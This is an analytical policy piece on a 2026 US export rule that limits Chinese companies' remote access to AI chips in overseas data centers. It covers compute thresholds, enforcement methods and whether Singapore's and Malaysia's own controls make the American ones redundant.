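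The legal position of data centers owned by Chinese companies is less clear. In May, BIS told "bona fide operators" that they could keep using their chips until further notice. In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, Hogan Lovells interprets this as covering chips that arrived without a valid license, and Holland & Knight notes that BIS did not define "bona fide". If such an operator supplies more than 12 million TPP to its parent company, the February deadline seems to apply to it as well, despite the May reassurance.

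The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which pick things like videos on social media or products in an online shop, because BIS thinks they do not pose the same threat. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on a recommender. But the chips that run recommenders can also train language models. Developers also increasingly build recommenders from the same kind of neural network as chatbots, so a data center operator may find it hard to tell which one a customer is training.

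### How much computing 12 million TPP provides

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

758 H100s exceed the threshold. They fit into 95 standard servers and, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, need a little over a megawatt of electricity.

Because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of each operation, dividing by 16 gives its speed in 16-bit operations, a common format for training. For the whole threshold, that is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. If a training job uses 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, it performs:

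7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about 2.3% of 10^26, the threshold at which the rescinded Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. At that rate, a company would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 and about thirteen months to reach 10^25, the figure CSIS gives for GPT-4.

So nobody can train a leading model of 2026 below the threshold in a useful amount of time, but a company could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, the basis for its R1 model. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A company just under the threshold could do that much computation in a little over four months, or less with the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. It would also have more than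 enough computing power to fine-tune an existing open model on answers distilled from an American one.

The rentals that worried U.S. policymakers exceeded the threshold. The engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives in 2025 used 2,400 chips, which would be roughly three times the threshold if they were H100s. Tencent reportedly used 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese company, more than forty times the threshold.

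With newer chips, it takes fewer to reach the limit. CSIS's comparison of the GB300 with the H100 implies a TPP of about 60,000 for the GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

The 201st GB300 would cross the threshold, so three full racks of 72 chips would exceed it. The GB300's high score comes from its 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for running models. In 16-bit training, 200 GB300s do about a third less work than 758 H100s, so the threshold is somewhat stricter for a customer who trains models on GB300s.

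The threshold measures how much computing power customers have at one time, not how long they keep it. A company that rents 750 H100s for three years can perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations without crossing it. One that rents 7,500 for nine days can perform less than a tenth as many, but its data center needs a license. A limit on total operations would better match the danger from training, though a data center would have to add up each customer's use over months or years.

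### Whether selling model access counts

The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power that a data center provides "to or for" a Chinese company. An AI model uses a data center's chips each time it answers a question, so those words could cover a developer that serves its model to Chinese customers from an overseas data center. BIS also says it wants to keep the chips from being used for "training or running" advanced models.

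On the other hand, BIS states in its summary that the rule is meant to stop companies from countries of concern from training such models. A customer with model access cannot train anything on the developer's chips or choose what software the chips run. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS's old position on hosted software also partly survives. That is weak evidence here, because the new license applies to the chips and not to the customer's access.

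The question therefore seems open, but it matters only for very large customers. At $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $17 million. A Singapore shop that uses a model to answer complaints will never need that much computing power. ByteDance might, since it was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models. If a tenth of that money paid for chip time at the same rate, it would cover about 4,600 H100s for a year, six times the threshold.

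Even then, the developer could probably serve ByteDance from the United States. The license is for exports, reexports and transfers abroad, and BIS describes its targets as "overseas data centers". A chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported, so a Chinese company can probably still rent large numbers of chips there without a license under this rule. BIS may be less worried about this because American investigators can inspect a data center in Virginia and demand its records far more easily than one in Malaysia, but the customer can take home the same trained model from either.

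### Licenses for chips going to five countries

A bank in Singapore or a university in Brazil now needs a licensed supplier for advanced chips even if no Chinese company will use them. This second requirement depends only on the destination and the buyer's parent company, not on the threshold of 12 million TPP. The rule also restores older license requirements for countries in several EAR groups, including much of the Middle East. In Japan and most of Europe, buyers without a Chinese parent company still do not need a license unless they plan to serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

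Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier files reports, but they are not exempt from section 744.24. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The table shows how the two requirements combine for a few data centers, assuming 60,000 TPP per GB300.

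| Location and owner of the data center | GB300s that Chinese companies will use | License under section 744.24 | License for the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, German owner | 100 | Not required | Not required |
| Germany, German owner | 300 | Required | Not required |
| Malaysia, Malaysian owner | None | Not required | Required |
| Malaysia, American owner | None | Not required | Not required, but reports are |
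| Malaysia, American owner | 300 | Required | Not required, but reports are |

BIS can supervise and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones, which is a reasonable ground for the exemption. But the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage over local rivals. If a Malaysian cloud company has to wait months for a license, its customers may move to a nearby Microsoft data center. A Japanese company building in Malaysia has the same disadvantage, although Japan is a close U.S. ally.

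The rule also affects companies that design their own AI chips. Since 2025, factories that make advanced chips have had to presume that certain designs are restricted AI chips unless the designer has official approval or the factory can show otherwise. The new rule gives factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country where exports of these chips require a license. Without that change, a designer in Singapore might have ordered from a foreign factory chips that Nvidia would have needed a license to sell it. Morrison Foerster says the industry had not expected some parts of the rule.

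BIS threatens consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It could require more licenses for chips, lower a country's standing in the American export control system, or put local companies on the Entity List. It could also seek restrictions on imports from the country, which would harm manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI. The agency's summary does not explain how BIS would decide that a government has tolerated evasion. A government that has never made it illegal to rent chips to Chinese companies may reasonably say it has no law to enforce.

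### The choice of countries

BIS says all five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule does not set out the evidence for each country. The article also asks how much licensing will achieve beyond what better enforcement of the existing controls would.

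Public evidence supports some of the choices. American prosecutors have described smuggling routes through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and all the companies that BIS put on the Entity List with Megaspeed were in those three countries. The case for Indonesia is weaker. Its best-known deal, the rental of Blackwell chips to the Shanghai startup INF Tech, was lawful, so it is a reason for section 744.24 but not evidence of smuggling. Brazil is the hardest choice to understand because no comparably well-known case involves it. BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish, but it could still have said what kind of risk it sees in each country.

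The license requirement has an advantage over the earlier rules. Before November, a seller that shipped chips to an apparently genuine Malaysian buyer broke the law only if the chips were for a Chinese company or the seller knew they were going on to China, which investigators often struggle to prove. Now the seller breaks the law if it ships to that buyer without a license, and BIS can impose civil penalties even if the seller did not realize it needed one. BIS also learns about the order before the chips leave and can deny the license if the buyer's business does not make sense.

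However, a smuggler can lie on a license application or move to a country where the rule does not require one. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, but smugglers will usually have moved by then. The Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by covering the whole world, though it offended many more governments. The November rule bothers fewer allies, but if it works, it will probably have to keep adding countries as smugglers move.

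### What a supplier has to know

The "knowledge" that section 744.24 requires includes awareness of a high probability that the chips will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. BIS can infer that awareness when a supplier consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A server maker that tells its sales staff never to ask about a data center's customers would therefore have a poor defense.

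The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in China or the other listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. This requirement is broader than the licensing test. If a Chinese group owns 49 percent of a Singaporean customer and no one else owns a large stake, the supplier has to examine the relationship, even though the customer may not have a Chinese ultimate parent. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says data centers serving companies from these countries must identify their end users.

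Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 GB300s to a new cloud company in Germany. The server maker could ask who will rent the chips, compare the order with the company's finances and look up the owners of its largest customers. If the company has no announced customers and most of its money comes from deposits by an Alibaba unit, the server maker should ask more questions or apply for a license. If the company instead shows contracts with German carmakers and later replaces them with a customer from Shenzhen, the server maker would not have had the necessary knowledge when it shipped the chips, and the cloud company would need the license for the change of use.

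Hidden owners are harder to detect. A Chinese company could have an associate in Tokyo set up a firm, sign the contract and hand over the passwords. The rule covers this even though the firm has no Chinese parent, because the data center is providing the computing "for" a Chinese company. But the data center has no easy way to find out, since company registers will show the associate's name. Payments are a better clue, because somebody has to supply millions of dollars that a new firm does not have. The data center can also see where the finished model goes and, unless users hide it, where they log in from.

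Reputable operators may decide that these checks cost more than small Chinese customers are worth and turn them all away. Others may try to stay under the threshold.

### Splitting a contract among data centers

Ten data centers could each rent 750 H100s to the same Chinese company. None would exceed 12 million TPP, but together the 7,500 chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, almost a quarter of 10^26.

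The rule partly addresses this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected to work as one, with shared computing resources, copies of the same data and work that can move between them. A cloud company therefore cannot divide one large cluster among several of its buildings and count each separately. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing for Chinese customers from the rest, so that they know how much they provide.

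If ten unrelated companies own the ten sites, the customer can connect the sites with its own software. It is uncertain whether that makes them linked data centers, and each operator would know only about its own contract. Training a single model across distant sites is slower because the chips have to exchange results over ordinary networks, although developers have found ways to make these exchanges less frequent. The customer may not need to connect the sites. It could test a different model at each one or use them all to run a model it has already trained.

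The simplest response would be to divide the threshold by ten, in line with the estimate from Tang and Tran's working group, but 76 H100s would then be enough to require a license. It might be better to leave the license threshold alone but require data centers to report smaller rentals to Chinese companies. BIS could then add up what each customer has rented from different providers. This would make an openly split contract easy to spot, but it would not reveal customers who use several front companies.

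BIS also needs to clarify whose computing counts toward the total. Its summary refers to supplying "companies" from the listed countries, while its explanation refers to access for "an entity". Ten unrelated Chinese startups with 76 H100s each would put their data center over the threshold if BIS counts all Chinese customers together, but each would be far below it if BIS counts them separately. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how computing is added up as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

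### Inspectors, location checks and records

BIS has few people to check compliance abroad. In early 2025, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and its announcement of the November rule did not mention additional inspectors. The rule will also give BIS's licensing staff more work, because Malaysia and Singapore are large markets for data centers and existing providers have only 90 days to obtain licenses. BIS could fall behind, which would in effect temporarily ban honest buyers, or it could approve applications quickly without checking them, which would make the requirement mostly a matter of paperwork.

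An officer who does visit a data center usually needs the host government's cooperation, as BIS did when its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police in 2025. Counting every chip in a large data center could take days, but the inspectors can take a random sample from the supplier's list of serial numbers. If 5 percent of the chips are missing, the chance that a sample of 59 includes at least one missing chip is:

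1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95 percent

If only 1 percent of the chips are missing, the inspectors need to look for about 300 chips. This check works only if the inspectors choose the serial numbers themselves and the operator cannot bring in chips from another site before the inspection. A successful inspection proves that the chips were there that day.

Remote checks could verify a chip's location between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. No part of mainland China is that close to Singapore, and a reply from Shanghai to a server there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot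 make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the key. A slow reply may just mean a bad connection, so it would call for a visit before anyone alleges a violation.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). This would help enforce the five-country requirement, which concerns chips that are moved. It would do almost nothing to enforce section 744.24, because a rented chip stays at the location its owner reported.

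For remote access, the useful evidence is in the data center's own records. Each kind answers a different question:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers checked on site | The chips are in the building that day | Who uses them |
| Signed location checks | A chip is near a trusted server | Who uses it |
| Power and network records | How many chips are working, and probably whether they are training a model | Whose model it is |
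| Billing and login records | How many chips an account uses, and for how long | Who is behind the account |

Power and network records help distinguish training a model from answering customers' requests. In a large training run, thousands of chips work near full power for weeks and constantly exchange data. Chips serving a chatbot are busier when its users are awake. But training a large recommendation model may look much like training a language model, so these records alone cannot show that a customer qualifies for the exemption.

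The records are more useful in combination, and comparing them doesn't require reading customers' data. If a data center draws enough electricity for 5,000 busy chips but bills customers for 3,000, somebody is using the other 2,000. If a small Japanese company's account is used to train a model for two months and then to send several terabytes to an address in China, investigators have good reason to ask who owns the company.

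But the operator keeps all these records and can falsify them if it is part of the scheme. BIS could get fairly good information about the data centers that apply by requiring an outside auditor or automatic reports from the chips as a condition of each license. It would still need inspectors for the data centers that hide their Chinese customers and never apply.

### Who wrote the rule, and how China responded

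The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule. This is a strange thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

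A few days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the Commerce Department was completing such a rule itself, and that the rule might help answer criticism of the department. Commerce and the Treasury were already publicly at odds over Megaspeed. The White House may have taken over a draft that BIS had already started, or BIS may have wanted to make clear who was responsible for the result, but the public statements don't confirm either explanation.

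Who wrote the rule matters less than whether it works, but the authorship may cause practical problems because BIS has to explain terms that other officials chose and decide on companies' applications. BIS issued the 132-page rule without inviting comments first, according to CyberScoop, so data center operators could not point out unclear passages before they had to comply. Acting quickly had some value, since a long public debate would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and suppliers time to ship more chips. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS can still revise the rule.

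Congressional critics of China welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step" and said that it closed loopholes China had used for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Morrison Foerster was more guarded and advised data center operators, cloud providers and chip companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations.

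China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit. A Malaysian company that rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer may be breaking no Malaysian law, but it now needs permission from Washington. The United States answers that the company agreed to American conditions when it bought chips made with American technology. This argument is easier to defend for future purchases than for chips bought before November, when the company had no reason to expect a limit on its customers.

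The Chinese commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders. BIS had published the rule for inspection on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. China may have a chance to bargain over the rule because the suspension of the Affiliates Rule expires on January 10, 2027, five weeks before existing data centers must have licenses.

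## Do Singapore's and Malaysia's own controls make American ones redundant?

BIS's new license requirement applies to Singapore and Malaysia, which were already using export laws, customs services and police to combat chip smuggling. By November 2026, Singapore had been investigating suspected fraud over Nvidia servers for 21 months and had charged four people and four companies. Malaysia had required its own permit to send American AI chips out of the country since July 2025. If these governments can stop their own companies from supplying restricted entities, an American license requirement may add little except delay.

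### The case for leaving enforcement to local authorities

Local police have powers that BIS agents lack abroad. BIS's inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The same day, Singaporean police took the passport of the company's chief executive, Alice Huang, so that she could not leave. BIS also has few officers in the region.

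Local governments also have better records of who owns a company. Singaporean companies must report anyone who controls more than 25 percent of their shares to a government register, and Malaysia has a similar register with a 20 percent threshold. A Chinese group with a 49 percent stake would fall below the limit in a 50 percent ownership test, but it should appear in either country's register. The registers depend on what companies report, but the police can check those reports against bank records.

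An American license on top of this makes honest buyers wait and tells a friendly government that Washington does not trust it. It might still be worthwhile if it caught more smugglers, but that depends on whether the two governments look at different evidence. Suppose that local investigators find 60 percent of illegal shipments and that BIS would find 30 percent by itself. If they find cases independently, the share that at least one of them finds is:

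1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 72 percent

If BIS finds only cases that the local police would have found anyway, the total stays at 60 percent.

The United States has accepted before that another country's controls can make its own redundant. In December 2024 it tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment but exempted countries with similar controls of their own, such as Japan and the Netherlands, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The same package put some Japanese companies on the Entity List, so Washington could rely on a country's law without trusting every company there.

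Japan and the Netherlands qualified because their controls aligned with the American ones. For Singapore and Malaysia, the argument depends on whether their laws cover the same conduct as the American rules.

### Singapore's export law and the fraud charges

Singapore's main export law, the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002*, covers listed strategic goods, related technology, and other items that could help build weapons of mass destruction. A company needs a permit to export a listed item or send it through Singapore. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), a circular to traders, states that Singapore's controls follow the main multilateral export control regimes and UN sanctions, and describes other countries' controls on advanced chips and AI as unilateral.

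The American classification for AI chips, 3A090, is one of those unilateral controls. The multilateral lists have older entries for powerful computers, which may cover some AI servers. But those entries rate computers by their performance on the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations. AI mostly uses low-precision arithmetic, so a server that is excellent for AI can score poorly.

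The Ministry of Home Affairs stated Singapore's position on November 12, 2026, four days before BIS announced its rule. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it expects companies to take them into account and does not condone getting around them "through fraud or dishonest practices". Reed Smith's *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries export controls* interprets the 2025 circular similarly, saying that the authorities have no duty to enforce foreign controls but will not let businesses use Singapore as a conduit.

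Singapore has used fraud charges to prosecute people over Nvidia chips. American suppliers ask buyers where their servers will end up, because the suppliers could be liable if the servers go to China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation. Prosecutors alleged that two of them had assured a supplier that the servers would go only to authorized end users. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* that by July 2026 the authorities had added fraud and money-laundering charges against four people and had charged four companies. Some of the offenses carry up to 20 years in prison.

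To win such a case, prosecutors need to prove that the buyer lied to the supplier, and they do not need a Singaporean ban on sending chips to China. But the supplier would have had much less reason to ask about end users if the United States did not control the chips. So if the United States dropped its controls because Singapore was prosecuting buyers, Singapore would soon have few such cases to bring.

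### Malaysia's permit for American chips

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act covers the export, transshipment, transit and brokering of strategic goods. Parliament passed it in 2010, several years after investigators found that a Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear weapons program.

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. The ministry relied on a catch-all provision for goods not on Malaysia's control list. It requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the goods. The ministry said it was considering adding the chips to the list.

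Malaysia's permit requirement goes further than Singapore's approach because it applies even when no one has lied. A trader who truthfully declares that a crate of Nvidia chips is going to Shanghai still needs Malaysia's permission. The term "American origin" is open to some argument, since factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but the ministry clearly meant to include them.

However, the permit applies only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. A data center in Johor, the state where most of the country's new facilities are, does not need the permit to rent its chips to a Chinese company.

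The table compares how the three countries' laws appear to treat four kinds of transaction when no weapons or Entity List companies are involved.

| Transaction | Singapore | Malaysia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer lies to a supplier about where servers will go | Fraud | Possibly fraud or a false customs declaration | A violation if the chips go to China without a license |
| A trader openly sends American AI chips to China | Permit needed only if the servers meet a multilateral listing | Permit needed | License needed |
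| A local data center openly rents 300 GB300s to a Chinese company | Lawful | Lawful | License needed |
| A Chinese company's local subsidiary openly buys access to an American model | Lawful | Lawful | No general license requirement |

The laws overlap most in the first two rows, where someone moves chips to another country. In the third, only the American rule applies.

### Remote access and foreign-owned companies

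Singapore's law covers some transfers over a network. Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a transfer to include the electronic transmission of controlled technology. The agency's *Strategic Goods Control* (2026) adds that making such technology accessible on a computer in Singapore can also count. An engineer who puts controlled chip designs on a server for colleagues in Shanghai would therefore probably need a permit.

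Singapore's definition seems to leave out ordinary rentals and model access because the customer receives no controlled technology. BIS gave much the same reason in its 2009 letter on cloud computing. Malaysia's act also covers the transmission of technology and appears to have the same gap.

Chee Wee Kiong, in The Straits Times' *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026), stresses that physical diversion and remote access are separate legal questions. He defends Singapore by pointing out that a Chinese AI project running on Nvidia chips may be renting them lawfully abroad rather than using smuggled ones. That is a fair point, but it also limits the argument that Singapore's controls make American ones redundant. Singapore's prosecutions are good evidence that it acts against diversion, but almost no evidence of how it would deal with rentals that its law allows.

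The argument is therefore much stronger against the November rule's license for chips going to the five countries than against its license for data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. BIS justifies the chip license by the risk of diversion, which Singapore and Malaysia already try to prevent, but neither country restricts data centers from serving Chinese companies on a large scale.

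Both countries apply the same laws to foreign-owned and local companies. One of the three men Singapore charged in February 2025 is a Chinese national. But neither country has a headquarters test, so neither can refuse a company something just because its parent is Chinese. The Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are free to buy American models unless they break some other law.

Malaysia has gone further than the United States in one respect. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that after BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Unlike the American listing, this instruction could take away the buildings and electricity that the companies' existing chips need. The ministry did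 not explain what penalty an operator would face for ignoring the instruction, but a foreign agency could hardly have given it.

### Who can find a breach

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 without any foreign request. They didn't learn that the United States was also interested in the company until BIS inspected it on June 24. The two governments came to suspect Megaspeed separately, which suggests they were looking at different evidence. This weakens the claim that American controls add nothing to detection. But the two governments could have learned more by working together from the start.

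Singapore's case stalled, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs, because the police could not tell from Singapore's records alone whether servers exported to Malaysia had then gone somewhere other than the declared destination. The companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore without the servers ever entering the Singaporean market.

Suppose a supplier sells 1,000 servers and the buyer declares that all of them are going to a data center in Malaysia. The supplier has the order, the serial numbers and the buyer's promises about end users. Singapore has the export declaration and the buyer's bank records. Malaysian customs has the import declaration, and an inspector can count the servers in the building. If the count is 700, the serial numbers show which 300 are missing. No single government has all of this information, and the most important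 records may belong to an American company.

Singapore says it asked for those records, but that Supermicro, the American server maker it wanted information about, cooperated only to a limited extent. Police and prosecutors raised the problem with American officials on July 7, 2025, and repeated the request several times from September. In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked the evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offense related to the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed. They also gave back her passport and barred her from returning to Singapore, and she left the same day.

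Chee argues that Singapore cannot be blamed for failing to prove facts when others held the evidence. That seems right as a matter of criminal law. The Justice Department had its own criminal investigation, which may explain its reluctance to share information, but it has not said so publicly. If the Americans withheld records that Singapore needed, a new license requirement is an odd response to Singapore's failure to prove those facts.

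Still, a government cannot use evidence it is unable to get, whoever is at fault. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and six people, but none of the six has been in the country since the investigation began, so it might struggle to bring them to trial even with better evidence. BIS, by contrast, can cut off future supplies without arresting anyone.

Malaysia has published less about its investigations. On November 18, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Malaysia had not received evidence of data center tenants re-exporting chips in violation of American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He wanted to know who had done it and to see the shipping manifests, adding, "We cannot simply accuse." The next day, a deputy minister told parliament that the ministry would review chip shipments with customs and enforcement agencies,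 according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

By then Malaysia had required the permit for 16 months but, like Singapore, was waiting for evidence from elsewhere. A smuggler would not apply for a permit, so officials can enforce the requirement against smugglers only by comparing the chips that entered Malaysia with those still there. The November review suggests that they had not done this thoroughly.

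Singapore and the United States now seem to be trying to fix this. Senior officials discussed Megaspeed in Washington on November 12 and 13 and agreed to keep talking, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026). On November 24, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the two countries were working on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). This sounds like a change from the ministry's statement twelve days earlier that Singapore does not enforce such controls, though the two positions are compatible if Singapore shares evidence and leaves the United States to impose the penalties.

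### What each government gains from enforcing

Singapore has strong reasons to act against smuggling. It earns little from servers that pass through on their way to Malaysia, but a reputation for smuggling could cut its own companies off from the chips they need. The day after BIS announced the rule, two Singaporean ministries said they were exploring how to secure "trusted access" for the country's companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Ng's *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (2026) reports that digital minister Josephine Teo also wants American developers to keep expanding in Singapore, where Anthropic and OpenAI both opened facilities in 2026.

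Malaysia has less to lose from stopping chip smuggling than from restricting chip rentals. Smuggled chips leave the country and earn it nothing, while rented chips stay in Malaysian buildings, use Malaysian electricity and help pay for more construction. This may help explain why Malaysia requires a permit to re-export chips but has no rule against renting them to Chinese customers.

Mustaffa reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about RM123.5 billion across 86 projects. One anonymous source in Shanghai, who used to manage a Malaysian data center project, thinks that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia may never be built because of the American rule. A property consultant in Johor also expects projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers to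 have trouble raising money.

But Malaysia cannot simply side with those customers. The United States was its largest foreign investor over the same nine months, at about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. Malaysian data centers also depend on American chips.

This helps explain Malaysia's mixed response to the rule. Johari said that data center operators should comply with it and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects, but the government has not made the rule part of Malaysian law. Malaysia also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data center services for third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

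Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation in parliament on December 1. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips American companies produce in Malaysia go only to the United States. It would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere that invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. Anwar said he had told President Trump this when they met in Manila.

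Anwar was talking about making chips, while the November rule covers who receives and uses them, so his speech does not show whether Malaysia would help the United States stop a local data center from serving ByteDance. But Malaysia clearly does not want to treat companies differently because they are Chinese, which the headquarters test requires.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to become a hub for sending American chips on to China. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Thailand plans to examine the companies involved more closely, especially data centers. Thailand's main export control law, passed in 2019, covers goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, so the country may need new powers to control ordinary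 AI servers effectively.

Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect operations and investment. Indonesia has long lacked a single strategic trade law like Malaysia's, so the argument that local controls make American ones redundant is weaker there.

Brazil has had a law on exporting sensitive goods since 1995, but it applies mainly to weapons. Brazil also does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral regime that covers advanced computers. These are gaps, whether or not anyone has used them to divert AI chips.

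### Negotiated safeguards in the Gulf

The United States has required licenses to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2023, partly because of worries about their ties to China. G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, used to have close links with Huawei and other Chinese companies. It agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

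In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a partnership that included a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. It also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

That November, the Commerce Department approved sales equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, each company's allowance comes to:

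35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

That is more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a whole middle-group country.

The United States kept its license requirement when it granted the Gulf approvals, so they are not a precedent for relying on local controls. It used the requirement to bargain for safeguards and can refuse the next shipment if either company breaks its promises.

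The arrangement would also be hard to copy in Malaysia. G42 and Humain are closely tied to their governments, so when those governments promise to protect chips, they can make the companies comply. Malaysia has 117 approved data center projects with many owners, and the prime minister cannot make promises for all of them without a law. Singapore could more easily propose a short list of trusted companies, and its ministers may have this in mind.

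The Gulf states also offered large investments in the United States, so their approvals are poor evidence that Washington rewards good enforcement. Singaporean officials might notice that years of prosecutions did not keep their country off the November list, while the Gulf states got tens of thousands of the newest chips.

### Hong Kong's loss of separate treatment

Hong Kong shows that working local controls may not be enough. It has its own customs service and licenses imports and exports of strategic goods. For more than two decades after Britain returned it to China in 1997, the United States treated it separately from the mainland, so some goods that needed a license for Shanghai could go to Hong Kong without one.

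Hong Kong lost its separate status under American export controls in 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. In June the Commerce Department suspended the license exceptions that gave Hong Kong better treatment than the mainland, citing a greater risk that technology would reach the Chinese military or security services. By the end of the year, BIS had stopped listing Hong Kong as a separate destination. American export controls now count it as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a company headquartered there fails the headquarters test.

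The United States had concluded that Hong Kong was no longer independent enough of Beijing. Hong Kong's customs officers were no less competent than before, and no improvement in its licensing system could have answered that objection.

Unlike Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia do not take orders from Beijing. Singapore, like Hong Kong, says that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral measures, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it imposed its own export controls on Russia without waiting for the UN. So it can go beyond the multilateral lists when it thinks its own interests require it. It is less clear whether it would ever do the same to China, one of its largest trading partners.

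Ending Hong Kong's separate treatment did not stop diversion through the city either. After 2022, investigators repeatedly found that restricted chips had reached Russia through Hong Kong traders. The change gave the United States more power to refuse shipments, but American officials still had no way to search warehouses in Hong Kong.

### Whether wider controls improve local ones

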